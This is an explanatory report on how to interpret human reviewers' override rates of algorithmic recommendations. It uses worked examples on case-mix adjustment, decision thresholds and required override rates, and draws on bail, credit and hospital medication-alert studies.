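Adjustment can also reverse a comparison. The East office has the same mix as North, but its reviewers override more often.

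| | East | South |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 27 of 900 (3%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Complex cases | 25 of 100 (25%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All cases | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| Standardised to 70% routine, 30% complex | 9.6% | 7.4% |

South's overall override rate is about twice East's, even though East's reviewers override more often in both routine and complex cases. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If East instead had the higher rate in routine cases and the lower rate in complex cases, the choice of standard case mix could determine which office had the higher adjusted rate, and it would be better to report only the separate rates.

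When many characteristics matter at once, analysts usually adjust for them with a regression model. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analysed 102,887 alerts in a Seoul emergency department where doctors from several specialties treat patients. Internal medicine doctors overrode 60.8% of their alerts and emergency doctors 64.0%, an odds ratio of 0.87. This ratio divides the internal medicine doctors' overrides per non-override by the emergency doctors', so it equals 1 when the two groups override at the same rate. After adjustment for the doctor's seniority, the patient's severity and complaint, and the type of alert and drug, the ratio was 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.07, so the gap had disappeared. Adjustment widened the gap between surgical and emergency doctors, moving the odds ratio from 0.95 to 0.90.

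Other differences in override rates remain after adjustment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts at a US health system for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had an earlier prescription for one of these drugs and 4% when they did not. Primary care departments overrode 52% of their alerts, while the other specialties together overrode 27%, an odds ratio of about 3. Adjusting for earlier prescriptions, genetic type and whether the order came from a preset list reduced the ratio only to 2.72.

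The remaining gap may partly reflect case mix, so it doesn't prove that primary care doctors are more willing than their colleagues to override in identical cases. The model recorded earlier prescriptions only as present or absent, but clinicians overrode 75% of alerts when the last prescription was less than 409 days old and 29% when it was older. If primary care doctors more often renew recent prescriptions, that would explain some of the gap.

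The case categories must not depend on the reviewer's decision. If staff tend to label a case "complex" after deciding to override, to justify the extra work, comparing offices within each level of complexity will hide real differences in their override rates.

### Cut-offs and routing

Lowering an alert's cut-off adds alerts for borderline cases. Suppose an alert fires 500 times a month for borderline readings, of which reviewers dismiss 90%, and 500 times for clearly abnormal readings, of which they dismiss 50%. The override rate is 70%. If the hospital raises the cut-off to exclude borderline readings, the rate falls to 50%, even though reviewers are no more attentive. The hospital also loses the 50 borderline alerts a month that reviewers used to act on, and override figures will not show this loss.

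van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, studied a Rotterdam programme in which patients measured their own blood pressure at home. They calculated that raising the alert thresholds by 10 mmHg for systolic and 5 mmHg for diastolic pressure would roughly halve the number of alerts. Nurses had closed 77% of their reviews with paperwork alone and no clinical action. To estimate the time that higher thresholds would save, van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed that the share needing only paperwork would stay the same. It would probably fall, since the alerts that disappear are those closest to normal.

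Some tools recommend one of two options in every case, so moving the cut-off changes the recommendation instead of removing it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city on the US east coast, where a tool recommended detaining roughly the riskiest 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, for an overall rate of 18%. If the city lowered the cut-off so that 30% of defendants received a recommendation to detain, and those two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to about 25%.

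That is only a rough forecast. The newly flagged defendants would be less risky than those already flagged, so judges would have more reason to release them. But the recommendation itself also influences judges. In the same city, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched to detention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

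Routing, the choice of which cases go to a person, can change the override rate even more. In the earlier lender example, loan officers override 10% of 2,000 borderline applications while software decides the other 8,000. If the lender instead sends officers all 10,000 applications, and they override 0.5% of the clear ones, they make 240 overrides in total, a rate of 2.4%. The officers treat borderline applicants the same as before, but a regulator who saw only the two rates might think that oversight had collapsed.

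Hospitals may soon see the opposite change in radiology. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites a study of more than half a million chest X-rays in which software could triage 54.8% autonomously. If radiologists disagree with the software on 5% of all X-rays, but on none of those it triages alone, their override rate will rise from 5% to 11% when they read only the rest.

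Filtering lowers the override rate when it removes recommendations that reviewers would have rejected. In *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, technicians checked alerts from wearable sensors and dismissed about half before a nurse saw them. Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts need no action and technicians correctly remove 50 of those. Nurses then see 50 alerts, of which 30 need no action, so a nurse who makes no mistakes would override 60% of alerts instead of 80%.

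An organisation can also show reviewers the doubtful cases without a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows mathematically that withholding recommendations for a middle band of scores can improve decisions when people are reluctant to depart from advice. These cases then no longer count towards the override rate, which is likely to fall even though reviewers are exercising more judgement.

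### What to split by

The direction of an override usually matters most, because the two directions affect people differently. In the bail study, judges were far more likely to override a recommendation to detain than one to release. But recommendations to release were so much more common that slightly more than half of all overrides went against the defendant. Some of these overrides may reflect the defendant's poverty more than the judge's disagreement, since Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who did not pay monetary bail as detained.

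Overrides that go mostly in one direction can also point to a fault in the tool. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, considers banks whose staff can raise or lower a borrower's credit rating after a statistical model proposes one. If staff mostly raise ratings, the model may be overestimating the risk of default, and if they mostly lower them, the model may be underestimating that risk. Tasche suggests that if further checks find no such error, the bank may need to change its rules for overrides.

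Splitting override rates by type of recommendation and by site helps locate a sudden change. At the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* traces the rise mostly to one site, with more complex patients and many new nurses, around the time the group stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Investigators found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software.

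Comparing override rates across score bands shows whether overrides cluster near the cut-off, where a little extra information could reasonably change the decision. If reviewers override as often at extreme scores as at borderline ones, they may be ignoring the score, or they may know something important that is unrelated to it.

Splitting override rates by the group affected can reveal unequal treatment, but only if the analysis records the direction of each override. Two ethnic groups may both have an override rate of 10% even if reviewers mostly override the tool to help members of one group and to penalise members of the other. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did.

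### Using the tool's stated confidence

Some tools attach a probability to each recommendation. If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence are right. An organisation can then calculate the expected error rate for any group of cases by adding up the chances of error and dividing by the number of cases. Suppose one office has 900 cases at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%. It should expect 45 + 40 = 85 errors, or 8.5%. An office with 500 cases at each level should expect 25 + 200 = 225 errors, or 22.5%, so the two offices should have very different override rates. An organisation can make this estimate without a panel of experts, but the estimate will be too low if the tool is overconfident, so someone still has to compare the tool's probabilities with local outcomes.

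Tasche uses a similar method for credit ratings. Each grade has a stated probability of default, and the method treats grades with an above-average probability as "risky" and the others as "safe". It then adds the borrowers expected to default despite a safe grade to those expected to repay despite a risky one. The total depends on how well the model separates defaulters from other borrowers, which bankers measure with an accuracy ratio from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). In an idealised case, the expected error rate is 32% for an accuracy ratio of 0.5 and 18% for 0.8.

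Tasche proposes this figure as a ceiling for the override rate rather than a target, because experts cannot identify most of the misclassified borrowers in advance. A rate above the ceiling means staff are making unnecessary overrides or the model is weaker than the bank believed. The ceiling is generous because, with a default rate of 1%, nearly all of the 18% are borrowers who repaid despite a risky grade, and that grade may have been reasonable. The ceiling also covers only moves between "safe" and "risky", so a bank that counts every one-grade change as an override can't compare its rate with it.

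### When subgroups become too small

Every split leaves fewer cases in each group. Two directions, five score bands and four types of case make 40 groups, so 1,000 decisions leave an average of 25 in each. At an override rate of 4%, that is an average of one override per group. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode 13 of 18 alerts about breastfeeding, or 72%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 90%, which is too wide to tell whether the override rate for these alerts differed from the department's average of 64%.

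Adjusted rates are also less precise, because standardisation can give a lot of weight to a small group. East's 100 complex cases are 10% of its work but carry 30% of the weight in its standardised rate. Before standardisation, South's override rate is 5.8 percentage points higher than East's, with a margin of error of 2.4. After standardisation, East's is 2.2 points higher, with a margin of 3.0, so the reversal could be due to chance. South's higher overall rate is poor evidence that its reviewers override more readily, but the data don't show which office's reviewers do.

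Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing unusual is happening in any of 40 groups, about two will still fall outside a 95% range by chance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, asks senior clinicians to look for clusters of overrides and to distinguish random variation from bias or drift. This distinction is easier to make if the organisation chooses a few groups to compare in advance and checks any unusual result against the next month's data.

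### Differences that the records miss

Adjustment makes cases comparable only on what the organisation has recorded. The bail judges received a report with details that the tool did not use, including a full description of the charges and notes from a pretrial officer. In about 8% of cases, the officer recommended departing from the tool, nearly always towards detention. Two defendants with the same score could therefore look very different to a judge, and an analyst without the reports would see the judge treating seemingly identical cases differently.

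*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that reviewers often don't know which information the tool already has. For example, a judge might override a score because of a defendant's previous arrests even though the score already includes them. So the fact that reviewers have information the tool lacks does not show that they used it in a particular override.

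Unrecorded details may matter less in some courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model on each judge's decisions and found that small formulas using factors such as criminal history, age and type of charge could generally capture those decisions. But a formula that fits most of a judge's decisions may fail on unusual ones, and overrides are often unusual.

Where outcomes are available, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a direct test of whether experts are using information that the records lack. The test pairs cases that look alike in the records, swaps the experts' predictions within each pair, and checks whether the original predictions fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones. Experts pass if the difference is more than chance would explain, but they can still be less accurate overall than the algorithm.

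Without outcome data, an analyst can still calculate how large a hidden difference between cases would have to be to explain a gap in override rates. Suppose two offices have adjusted override rates of 5% and 8%, and reviewers in both override 30% of cases where the applicant brings new documents and 4% of the rest. New documents would explain the whole gap if applicants brought them in about 4% of cases at the first office and 15% at the second. Staff will often know whether that is plausible, and reading a few hundred case files would show whether it is true. The offices could also exchange a random sample of files, with all the notes, to see whether their reviewers decide the same cases differently.

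## Why no override rate is good in itself

Adjusting for case mix can show that one office overrides more often than another in similar cases, but not which office is right. That depends on how often a good reviewer would override, given what reviewers can see and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When to override

Let p be the chance that the tool's recommendation is wrong in a particular case, given everything the reviewer knows. Let M be the cost of leaving a wrong recommendation in place, and F the cost of overriding a right one. Following the recommendation does harm only if the tool is wrong, so its expected cost is p·M. Overriding does harm only if the tool is right, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·F. The reviewer should override when (1 − p)·F is less than p·M, which rearranges to

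p > F/(F + M).

If accepting a wrong recommendation does as much harm as overriding a correct one, the reviewer should override only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right. If it does nine times as much harm, the reviewer should override whenever the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds 10%.

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* attributes this threshold model to Pauker and Kassirer. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula with M as the benefit of treating the sick and F as the harm of treating the healthy. Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be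 almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

F and M swap values when the recommendation is reversed. Suppose a court considers a wrongful release four times as harmful as a wrongful detention. A judge should then override a recommendation to release when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%, but override a recommendation to detain only when that chance exceeds 80%. If the court instead considered a wrongful detention four times as harmful, the thresholds would swap, so people who disagree about the harms will also disagree about the right override rate.

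### A worked example

Suppose a clinic uses a tool to pick out patients who can skip a follow-up test, and 4% of its recommendations are wrong. For 10% of these patients, the referral letter mentions a symptom that is missing from the tool's data. A doctor who reads the letters knows that the tool is wrong for 25% of patients with this symptom, but has no other way to tell which recommendations are wrong. Out of 10,000 patients the tool picks out, 1,000 have the symptom, and 250 of them need the test. Among the other 9,000, 150 need it, or about 1.7%.

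| Cost of a missed error (mistaken override = 1) | Threshold | Best override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 400 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 900 |
| 99 | 1% | 100% | 9,600 |

If a missed test is as bad as a needless one, even the patients with the symptom fall below the threshold, so the doctor should never override. If a missed test is four times as bad, the doctor should order the test for everyone with the symptom. Three quarters of those overrides will reverse correct recommendations, and the number of wrong decisions will more than double. But the weighted total of errors, counting 1 for each needless test and 4 for each missed one, will fall from 1,600 to 1,350. If a missed test is 99 times as bad, the clinic should test everyone and do without the tool.

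Reviewing can therefore be worthwhile even when most overrides are mistaken. The share of overrides that are correct must exceed F/(F + M), which is 50% when all errors are equally serious but only 20% in the second row.

None of the best rates in the table equals the tool's error rate of 4%. The two would be equal if the doctor could tell exactly which recommendations were wrong. There may also be no single best rate. If a missed error is three times as bad as a mistaken override, the threshold is exactly 25%, and all rates from 0% to 10% are equally good as long as the doctor overrides only for patients with the symptom.

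An auditor who later learned which patients had needed the test would find that 750 of the 1,000 overrides were mistaken, and might tell the doctor to stop overriding. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information available when the decision was made. Experts who judge overrides should therefore see the file as the reviewer saw it, without the later results.

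If the doctor overrode at the best rate but chose the 1,000 patients at random, like Reviewer B, only 40 of the 400 patients who needed the test would get it. The total cost would be 2,400, which is 50% more than if nobody had overridden anything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss from following a tool too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. All of this doctor's loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. The paper measures both losses by their effect on results, because distance from the best rate can mislead. For example, if neither the person nor the tool has any useful information, every rate does equally badly.

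The total would also rise to 2,400 if the tool had already taken the symptom into account, and so was wrong about only 4% of patients with the symptom, but the doctor still overrode the tool for all of them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of mistake correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. Extra information never makes decisions worse, on average, when people combine it correctly, but it can when they neglect the overlap.

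### When the best rate is zero

A reviewer who has no information beyond what the tool uses may do best never to override it. This assumes that the tool uses the information well and that its cut-off reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the cut-off is wrong, the reviewer can still improve decisions by overriding, though moving the cut-off would be simpler.

There is a lot of evidence that human discretion can make decisions worse when the tool is more accurate than the person. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) traces the finding that simple formulas often predict better than experts to Meehl in 1954. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), covered 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination performed 0.54 standard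 deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, and 0.46 better than the person alone where the person was better. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time.

Such averages don't show what will happen in a particular workplace. People are generally poor at spotting lies, so they had little to add to the model. But a doctor who is less accurate than a tool overall may know something decisive about one patient in 50. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* argues for asking whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm an organisation can realistically use. *Auditing for Human Expertise* tests this on emergency doctors' decisions about patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding,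 and makes a case for experts working with an algorithm even when it is much more accurate than they are.

An organisation can also design a tool so that its staff have something to add. *Better Together* (2025) describes a child protection experiment in which the agency gave its algorithm only families' histories and left information about current concerns to the workers. The researchers think this may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other.

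If reviewers can't make decisions more accurate, the organisation has to say what the review is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list roles a person might have besides correcting errors and bias, including resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. A benefits claimant may value a hearing from a person even if it doesn't change the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives people three functions in software security: deciding what the system ought to do, answering for the results and being able to stop it. None of these requires approving individual actions, so an override rate doesn't show how well people perform them. A drill that times how long it takes to halt the system would be more useful.

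Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also concludes that requiring such oversight legitimises faulty tools and shifts the blame for harm onto junior staff. Green would require agencies to justify each tool publicly, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval before using it.

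### Reasons other than accuracy

So far, M and F have stood for the harm from a wrong prediction or diagnosis, but reviewers may have good reasons to depart from an accurate prediction. Age is an example in criminal sentencing. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports Stevenson and Slobogin's finding that 18-year-old defendants had, on average, twice the risk scores of 40-year-olds. Young people commit more crime, but courts may consider them less to blame for it.

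In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received risk-based sentencing recommendations. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, "suggestive of alternative objectives", and the recommendations did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to the abstract of the paper's 2019 version, judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Much of this leniency would count as error if reoffending were the only measure, but some of it may be what the law intends if youth reduces blame.

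The threshold rule can allow for mercy. If a harsh sentence harms a young person more or is less deserved, M is higher when the tool recommends one, and the judge should override that recommendation at a lower chance of error. Two courts with the same tool and the same views about youth would then have different override rates if one saw more young defendants.

A benefits agency might also have to keep health records out of its tool for legal or privacy reasons, while a caseworker may consider an illness that the claimant mentions. Green describes a widely held principle that government decisions should respond to people's individual circumstances, which fixed rules cannot always do. But officials are also supposed to treat everyone alike, and Green sees no objective way to settle how much discretion they should have.

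Other motives are harder to defend. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) says discretion can do good or harm, and cites Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override low risk scores for Black defendants. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. An organisation that allows overrides for reasons other than accuracy should list the acceptable reasons in advance and have staff record which one they used, because otherwise anyone could later excuse a mistaken override as mercy.

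### Rates close to zero

Guidance for organisations often treats reviewers' constant agreement with a system as a warning. A June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists sound practices for AI agents that include investigating both constant agreement and overrides that suggest "pervasive misalignment". The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override frequency and the error detection rate among possible performance indicators, and warns that a system needing frequent intervention is deficient. Neither document specifies what override rate is too low or too high.

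The UK regulator, the ICO, was more careful about agreement in its early guidance. It said in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation. But according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed and also could not show they had genuinely assessed the cases.

There are good reasons to worry about low override rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that radiologists' accuracy in the mammogram experiment described earlier fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had the images, so most could presumably have reached the right answer without the suggestion. The same source cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect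 one.

Suppose staff override five of 50,000 recommendations in a year, and the tool is wrong in 4% of cases. At least 1,995 of its 2,000 errors get through, so the review is barely working as a check on errors. Whether staff should have overridden more often depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a mistaken override. With the warning sign and harms from the clinic example, they should have made about 5,000 overrides if a missed error is four times as bad, but none if the two are equally bad.

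The objection is stronger for gross mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or data from another person's file. The tool is then almost certainly wrong, and the reviewer should override it at any plausible threshold. If one file in 1,000 contains such a mistake, 50,000 files contain about 50, and staff who made five overrides missed at least 45. Where reviewers can see the whole file, a rate this low over this many decisions is a good reason to investigate. There may still be an innocent explanation, since an earlier check may remove gross mistakes, or staff may correct the data and rerun the tool without logging an override.

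Reading accepted cases at random is a slow way to find out whether reviewers are missing obvious faults. If one file in every 1,000 contains a gross mistake, an auditor would need to read about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Planting 50 obvious faults is quicker. If reviewers catch 45 of them, the low override rate probably reflects how rare such faults are. If they catch five, most files are not getting a proper reading. The EDPS checklist recommends regular tests of this kind, provided they do not harm anyone or impair the reviewers' work. It also recommends periodic tests of how staff decide without the tool.

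*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends comparing the time reviewers have with the time a competent review takes, and having reviewers record a judgement before they see the tool's recommendation. Suppose those first judgements differ from the recommendation in 8% of cases, but the final decisions differ in only 0.01%. Reviewers who first disagree with the tool are then almost always switching to its recommendation. That is sensible if the tool is usually right in those cases, but it is a sign of automation bias if the files contain evidence that the tool is wrong.

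Attentive reviewers may also choose not to override because mistakes have different consequences for them than for the organisation. The EDPS notes that staff may fear the consequences if they override a recommendation that later proves correct. Albright argues that lenient recommendations give judges "cover", since a mistake harms a judge less when it agrees with the recommendation. In the clinic example, if a missed error is four times as bad as a mistaken override, the best override rate is 10%. But if the risk of blame makes a mistaken override four times as bad for the doctor as before, the doctor's threshold for overriding rises from 20% to 50%, and the rate falls to zero. More training in spotting errors would not change this.

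### Why a required rate would not secure good review

A minimum override rate would be easy to check, and it would make clear to staff that they are allowed to disagree, which was far from clear to advisers in some of Poland's employment offices. But staff can meet a minimum with bad overrides as easily as with good ones. In the clinic example where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a minimum of 5% would require 500 overrides, when the best number is zero. If doctors overrode only decisions about patients with the symptom, 375 of the overrides would be mistaken, and the number of wrong decisions would rise from 400 to 650. If they chose patients at random to save time, it would rise to 860.

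An organisation could also meet a minimum override rate without reviewing the cases that most need it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidates' applications, and perhaps some of the middling "amber" ones, but rejects the low-scoring "red" candidates with a click. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. The organisation could meet the minimum by changing enough decisions about amber candidates, while still rejecting every red candidate without review.

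A maximum rate can reduce careless or prejudiced overrides of a good tool and help an organisation treat similar people alike, which is part of the case for lenders' limits on overrides. The harm it does depends on how much reviewers know. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a mistaken override, a 5% maximum would let the clinic's doctors test only half the patients with the symptom, so the clinic would lose half the benefit of the review. The limit would do the most harm when the tool broke down. If a faulty update made 30% of recommendations wrong, doctors would reach the limit after catching at most a sixth of the errors.

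Targets also change what staff are trying to do. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because their performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. An override target could similarly lead reviewers to hold back overrides they think are justified, or make ones they don't, to meet the target by the end of the month.

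It is safer to use an expected range as a prompt for looking at cases, provided nobody's appraisal depends on staying inside it. The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, so someone has to judge those decisions. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, but such a log omits the errors that reviewers accepted. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling decision logs across different outcomes, with 10% as an example rate. When there are too many decisions to review each one carefully, and the organisation can quickly reverse mistakes, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that auditing a sample catches more errors than asking someone to approve every decision.

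## Override rates for medication alerts in hospitals and clinics

Researchers have measured override rates in prescribing software for more than 20 years. In many studies, clinicians also read patients' records and judged whether the overrides were appropriate, so the override rate can be compared with the quality of the decisions.

### How an alert fires

When a prescriber enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's record and a set of drug rules, and displays a warning if a rule matches. The rules cover recorded allergies, duplicate drugs, dangerous combinations, and doses too high for the patient's age or kidney function.

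Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, describe the kidney alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. The software estimated creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, using the Cockcroft-Gault equation:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

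Weight is in kilograms, creatinine (a waste product in the blood) is in mg/dL, and the result is in millilitres per minute. A 75-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 has a clearance of about 38. Her clearance is below the cut-off of 50 for the diabetes drug metformin but above the cut-off of 30 for hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, so only an order for metformin triggers an alert. If her next blood test showed a creatinine of 0.9, her clearance would be about 51 and neither drug would trigger an alert.

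The Boston software also adjusted the default dose and linked to alternative drugs. A prescriber who kept the original order could select a reason, such as the patient having tolerated the drug before. At Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee, a prescriber who saw a kidney alert could change the dose, stop the drug, mark the dose as correct or defer the decision. Some hospitals also use "hard stops", which do not belong in an override rate because they block an order and prescribers cannot override them.

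### The published range

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, covers 23 studies with data collected between 2000 and 2017. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Each end of the second range comes from a study of a single type of alert. Cho and colleagues found an override rate of 29.4% for kidney alerts, and another study found a rate of 100% for allergy alerts in outpatients. The range therefore partly reflects which alerts the researchers chose to study.

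Some of the review's summary figures also don't match its table of studies. It gives 63.4% as the lowest share of allergy overrides that were appropriate, but in the table 63.4% is an override rate, and no study of allergy alerts alone has an appropriateness figure below 83%. For kidney alerts, it gives 27% as the lowest share, but the table includes a study with 12%. The ranges below come from the individual studies in the table, eight of which have no appropriateness figure.

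| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The lowest average override rate in the review, 46.2%, is also doubtful. The review attributes it to *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018), but according to that paper's abstract, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The lower figure may include three other types of alert that the study covered.

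Studies published since 2018 mostly report similar rates. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that staff on three cardiology wards at an English hospital overrode 69% of the 199 alerts that researchers observed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason, at 33%, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as the alert recommended.

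The override rates from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections range more widely, from 4% for Massmann and colleagues' painkiller alerts when the patient had no earlier prescription to 98.9% for Masud and colleagues' allergy alerts, which is higher than any allergy rate in the table. The recent evidence on whether overrides were appropriate is less direct than having a panel review each case. Masud and colleagues relied on patients' previous prescriptions, and Samal and colleagues on the reasons doctors selected.

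### Judging overrides from patients' charts

Cho and colleagues used the usual method for estimating how many overrides are appropriate. A group of six physicians, pharmacists and nurses first wrote criteria for reviewers to apply. Reviewers had to check whether the patient's kidney function had been low for six months or had only dipped, whether the notes and test results supported the prescriber's reason, and whether the prescriber had already tried a substitute. The group tested the criteria on 50 randomly selected overrides and revised them until its members agreed on more than 90% of the overrides.

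The researchers then sampled 300 of the 3,221 overrides of kidney alerts, 200 from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from a group who overrode less often. They sampled only from prescribers with more than 20 alerts, which excluded 544 of the 584 people who received any. After they removed duplicates, cancelled orders and missing records, 289 overrides remained.

A researcher extracted the relevant facts from each chart and an attending physician reviewed the case. A third person helped to settle disagreements. The last step was to measure how well the two reviewers agreed, using

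κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance can make a large difference to measured agreement. In McCoy (2010), *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury*, a dissertation on the Vanderbilt alerts, two kidney specialists agreed on whether an alert was appropriate in 85% of cases, but κ was only 0.46 because both considered most alerts appropriate and would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

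Cho and colleagues report a κ of 0.93 for agreement between reviewers, and the 11 studies in the 2020 review that report κ give values from 0.79 to 0.97. These values may overstate how objective the judgements are. Reviewers who revise their criteria until they agree will agree more often afterwards, and if the second reviewer works from the first one's summary of the chart, both can miss the same thing.

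Hindsight can bias reviewers because the chart also records what happened after the decision. If a patient's kidneys recovered the next day, a reviewer may consider the override reasonable even though the prescriber could not have known they would recover. The Vanderbilt reviewers' instructions limited the information and the period they could consider, which reduces this problem but relies on reviewers ignoring what they have already read.

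Charts also omit much of what prescribers know. McCoy found that orders and laboratory results were usually complete, but the records did not always show why a patient needed a drug or whether the patient had tolerated it before, so reviewers had to make assumptions and often disagreed. In Boston, physicians and nurse practitioners cited the patient's past tolerance of the drug as the reason for 180 of their 250 overrides, and reviewers considered only 32% of these appropriate. Reviewers sometimes could not find evidence for the reason in the chart, so they might not be able to tell a doctor who knew the patient well but wrote nothing down from one who had clicked on the first reason in the list.

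*Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) points out that most studies also judge only the overrides. If a doctor stops a useful drug because of a false alert, the case counts as an acceptance and nobody reviews it.

### Two alerts with the same override rate

A 2014 study led by Karen Nanji shows how little an override rate can reveal about whether overrides are appropriate. It covers outpatient practices in Boston between 2009 and 2011, the same setting and years as Cho and colleagues' study. Prescribers entered about two million medication orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts. They overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%). Reviewers judged 600 of the overrides and considered an average of 53% appropriate.

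Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but the reviewers reached nearly opposite verdicts on the two.

| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 92% | 12% |
| Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 71 | 9 |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 6 | 69 |
| Alerts not overridden, per 100 | 23 | 22 |

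Per 100 alerts of each type, prescribers inappropriately overrode about 11 times as many kidney alerts as allergy alerts, although the overall override rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points. A manager who saw only the override rates might plan the same response to both, such as showing fewer alerts. That could be sensible for allergy alerts, which prescribers usually had good reason to override, but it could also remove kidney alerts that the reviewers thought prescribers should have followed.

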